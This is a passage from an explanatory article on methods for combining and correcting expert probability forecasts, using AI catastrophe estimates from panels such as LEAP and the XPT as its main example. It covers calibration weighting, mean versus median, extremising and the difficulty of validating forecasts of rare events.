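The correction reduced the mean squared error of individual forecasts from 0.20 to 0.14, and that of the median of all the experts from 0.17 to 0.10. Someone who always says 50% would have an error of 0.25. These gains seem to be measured on the same events Little used to fit the curve, so they would probably be smaller on new events.

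The middle of the curve also depends on few events. One of the 40 events with a median below 50% happened, and 13 of the 16 above 75% did. If 22% of 69 means that 15 events happened in all, only one of the 13 in between did. If two or three of those 13 had turned out differently, the conversions for 50%, 60% and 70% would have changed considerably.

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) applies the correction to a July 2026 survey of 568 political scientists. The corrected median forecast was a 14% chance that two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede that autumn. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 17%, and three AI forecasting systems gave estimates of 26% to 42%. The experts also forecast what would follow if each event happened, such as whether a candidate who refused to concede would keep the winner out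 of office. Bright Line Watch suspects these conditional forecasts are too pessimistic as well, but leaves them uncorrected because it has no settled forecasts of that type. LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress have the same problem.

Applying a correction from one type of question to another can be dangerous. The formula above would cut a 2% forecast of an AI catastrophe to 0.02%, a hundredfold reduction based on American political events that experts mostly considered far more likely. The best-measured error in AI forecasting is in the opposite direction, with most forecasters expecting capabilities to improve more slowly than they did. But a panel that underestimated benchmark scores may have overestimated, underestimated or correctly judged the harm that capable systems will do.

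In Little's data, experts who had answered only one or two waves were the most pessimistic and the least accurate, while those who had answered ten or more were less pessimistic and more accurate. Either practice improves forecasts or better forecasters stay longer. In both cases, a correction fitted to a panel's early waves will be too strong in later waves.

### Cooke's method: test questions with known answers

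Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed a way to weight experts without waiting to see whether their forecasts come true. The analyst asks each expert test questions from the expert's field whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four ranges. Over many questions, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in those ranges if the expert is well calibrated.

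The table shows two experts who have each answered 20 test questions.

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Expert B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

The analyst first calculates 2N Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers in each range and p is the expected share. The result is 0.22 for Expert A and 12.4 for Expert B. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Expert B's ranges were too narrow, which led to a score of about 0.006.

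The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't score well just by giving very wide ones. Informativeness usually varies by a factor of only two or three, while the calibration scores here differ by a factor of about 160, so Expert B would get almost no weight. Many analysts also set a cut-off and give experts below it zero weight.

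The method suits a small panel because it takes an hour or two of each expert's time and doesn't require years of settled questions. Its results depend on how well the test questions match the real ones. For AI risk, an analyst could ask about last year's cybercrime losses in a particular country, the cost of training a little-known model or the number of incidents in a database. Specialists may remember some of the answers, in which case the test would partly measure memory.

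The calculation also counts each miss as separate evidence, so a test made up of AI benchmarks would penalise an expert several times for one misjudgement about the pace of progress. Analysts can reduce the problem by mixing subjects, but questions on cybercrime or electricity use are a weaker measure of how well an expert understands AI.

### Weighting by track record

Organisers can also weight experts by their past accuracy, as LEAP's organisers hope to do. Finding the most accurate experts takes a lot of data. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend starting with thousands of forecasters, asking at least 100 questions that settle within six to nine months, and picking the top 2%. In a panel of 339 experts, 2% is seven people, and LEAP asks fewer than 100 questions a year.

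For projects that can't wait, Atanasov and Himmelstein group the signs of skill into five types. They list them roughly from the strongest to the weakest:

- **Accuracy** on settled questions.
- **Agreement with the consensus**, measured by how far a person's forecasts are from the group's.
- **Behaviour**, such as how often people update their forecasts.
- **Psychological tests** of reasoning and open-mindedness.
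- **Expertise**, including knowledge tests, education and publications.

Expertise ranks last as a basis for weighting forecasts, although LEAP and most other expert panels choose their members by it. Expert panels are still useful because their organisers also want to know what experts think. But an organiser who wants accuracy should not give the most weight to the most-cited professor.

Even good weights improve a forecast only modestly. Take ten experts with independent errors, of whom five have an error variance of 1 and five have a variance of 2. A plain average has a variance of 0.15. The best possible weights, which count each of the better five twice as much, reduce this by 11%, to 0.133. Organisers who estimate the weights from a few dozen questions will get them partly wrong, and can end up with a less accurate forecast than a plain average. Johnson and colleagues found that weighting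 inflation forecasts by past accuracy gave larger errors than a plain average.

On catastrophe questions, the choice of weighting method could matter more than the decision to weight. Short-run accuracy in the XPT was unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk, so giving accurate participants more weight would hardly change the group's estimate. Giving more weight to those who best predicted other people's answers would change it a lot. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, but the median was 0.088% among the 20% of superforecasters who did best on that measure. They may have been better judges, or their views may simply have been close to the majority's, in which case the lower figure would be a product of the method.

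### Choosing the mean or the median

Even if organisers weight all experts equally, they have to choose how to average the forecasts. Suppose seven experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The median is 2%, the mean is 6.9%, and averaging the log-odds gives 2.2%. If the expert who said 30% leaves, the mean falls to 3.1%, so one departure from a small panel can halve the published estimate.

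On ordinary questions, the choice between median and mean matters less. In *AIA Forecaster*, the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.1110 and their mean 0.1123. The gap was wider for the public, whose median scored 0.1450 and mean 0.1586, presumably because the public gives more careless answers, which affect a median less. These results favour the median, but they come from questions where a forecast of 30% instead of 2% is usually a mistake. With AI catastrophes, the expert who says 30% may be the one who has understood the problem. A reader who thinks each of the seven experts is equally likely to be right should use the mean, 6.9%.

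### Pushing averages towards 0 or 1

An average of probabilities is often too close to 50%. Suppose three experts each start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. The average is 70%, but someone who had seen all three pieces would be more confident. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 12.7 to 1, or 93%.

Forecasters call the correction extremising. In the formula that Han and Budescu use for yes-or-no events, the new probability is

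p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

A γ above 1 extremises forecasts, meaning it moves them away from 50%. With γ = 3, the average of 70% becomes 93%. If all three experts had read the same report, the right answer would still be 70% and γ should be 1. The right γ therefore depends on how much information the experts share, which organisers rarely know. Earlier studies reviewed by Han and Budescu found that groups of experts need less extremising than other groups, and that medians need less than means.

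Some forecasts need the opposite correction. Han and Budescu fitted γ separately to thousands of forecasts in the European Central Bank's survey, and the median value was 0.91 for inflation and 0.73 for unemployment. Most unemployment forecasts were therefore too confident. In early 2001, two people forecast inflation for the same year, and the best value of γ was 0.62 for one and 3.91 for the other. These values were fitted after the outcome was known, so they show how much forecasters differ, not how well anyone could have corrected their forecasts beforehand.

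On a catastrophe question, even the direction of the correction is uncertain. With γ = 1.5, the formula lowers a median of 2% to 0.3%, because it uses 50% as the starting point and moves any lower forecast towards zero. But few experts start from a 50% chance of catastrophe. If two experts both started at 1% and each found separate evidence that raised their estimate to 2%, someone with all the evidence would estimate about 4%. Organisers should therefore leave catastrophe medians unadjusted, or publish any extremised figure beside the original.

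### Why rare events defeat these corrections

All of these corrections rely on settled questions or test questions, and for small probabilities organisers would need an impractical number. Suppose a panel keeps giving 2% to a certain kind of event, and a critic believes the true rate is 4%. The organisers want a test with a 5% chance of wrongly siding with the critic and an 80% chance of rightly doing so. The standard formula for the number of questions is

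n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]²

The panel would need about 390 independent questions, which would take about six years at LEAP's pace of 60 to 72 a year, even if every question concerned a 2% event and settled immediately. The experts' medians for 2030 were 0.3% with no scenario given and 1% under rapid progress, and telling those two probabilities apart would take about 600 questions. Questions about AI are also seldom independent, because one breakthrough or one new law can decide many of them together.

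Forecasters can appear well calibrated on unlikely events because of the outcomes of very few events. Little found that when political scientists gave an event less than a 10% chance, their average forecast was 5% and the events happened 3% of the time. But many experts forecast each of the 69 events, so a single unexpected outcome could have changed the result.

Low forecasts of an event are hard to compare unless the event happens. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

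### Asking for odds instead of percentages

How a question asks for a small probability can matter far more than any of these corrections. When the XPT's researchers surveyed the public about human extinction, the median answer was 5% in the version that asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million in the version that asked for odds, a 750,000-fold difference. The two versions also showed people different example probabilities, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

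People who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers, so they rarely give an answer between 0% and 1%. Someone who thinks extinction is "very unlikely" may type 5% without meaning one chance in 20. Odds make tiny probabilities easy to express, but they may encourage people to write a long string of zeros with little thought. Neither format gives a trustworthy estimate of what the public believes.

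AI experts handle numbers more easily, but they may still take cues from the question. The XPT's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and the experts' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%. One reader of the results suggested the experts had stayed close to the earlier estimates. A participant whose own estimate was 22% thought others had treated 10% as the highest respectable answer.

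A panel could measure the effect of the answer format by asking a random half of its experts for percentages and the other half for odds, with the same examples. It could also ask everyone about a few rare events with known rates, such as the yearly chance of dying in a plane crash. An expert who puts a one-in-a-million event at 1% is probably using small percentages loosely, so organisers should be cautious about their 1% for an AI catastrophe too. Once a panel has chosen a format, it should keep it, because switching between waves could move the median more than any change of opinion.

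### Whether weighting drives experts away

Cooke's method can give an expert's answers a weight of zero after a single afternoon of test questions. An expert who spends nine hours a year on surveys may not want to continue after learning this. No study has tested this in an expert panel. The closest evidence is the experiment in which online workers who learned their rank were less likely to return, and a weight of zero is a harsher message than a low rank.

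Unequal weights also give a panel the weaknesses of a much smaller one. Suppose that four of ten experts receive weights of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and the other six receive nothing. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weights gives an effective size of 2.8 experts. If the top-weighted expert puts the risk at 10%, the second at 2% and the other two at 1% each, the weighted mean is 5.8%. If the top-weighted expert then leaves and the organisers divide that weight among the remaining three in proportion to their existing weights, the mean falls to 1.6%.

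Organisers can soften this by guaranteeing every expert a minimum weight, such as half of an equal share. In a panel of ten, each expert's weight would then be between 5% and 55%. A new member could start with an equal share and keep it until enough of the questions they had forecast were resolved.

Publishing two figures would remove most of the reason for experts to resent low weights. An unweighted median would count every expert equally and show what the panel believes, while an accuracy-weighted figure would be the organisers' best forecast. Organisers could truthfully tell experts with low weights that they need as many people as possible for the median, because panel size matters much more for measuring opinion than for accuracy.
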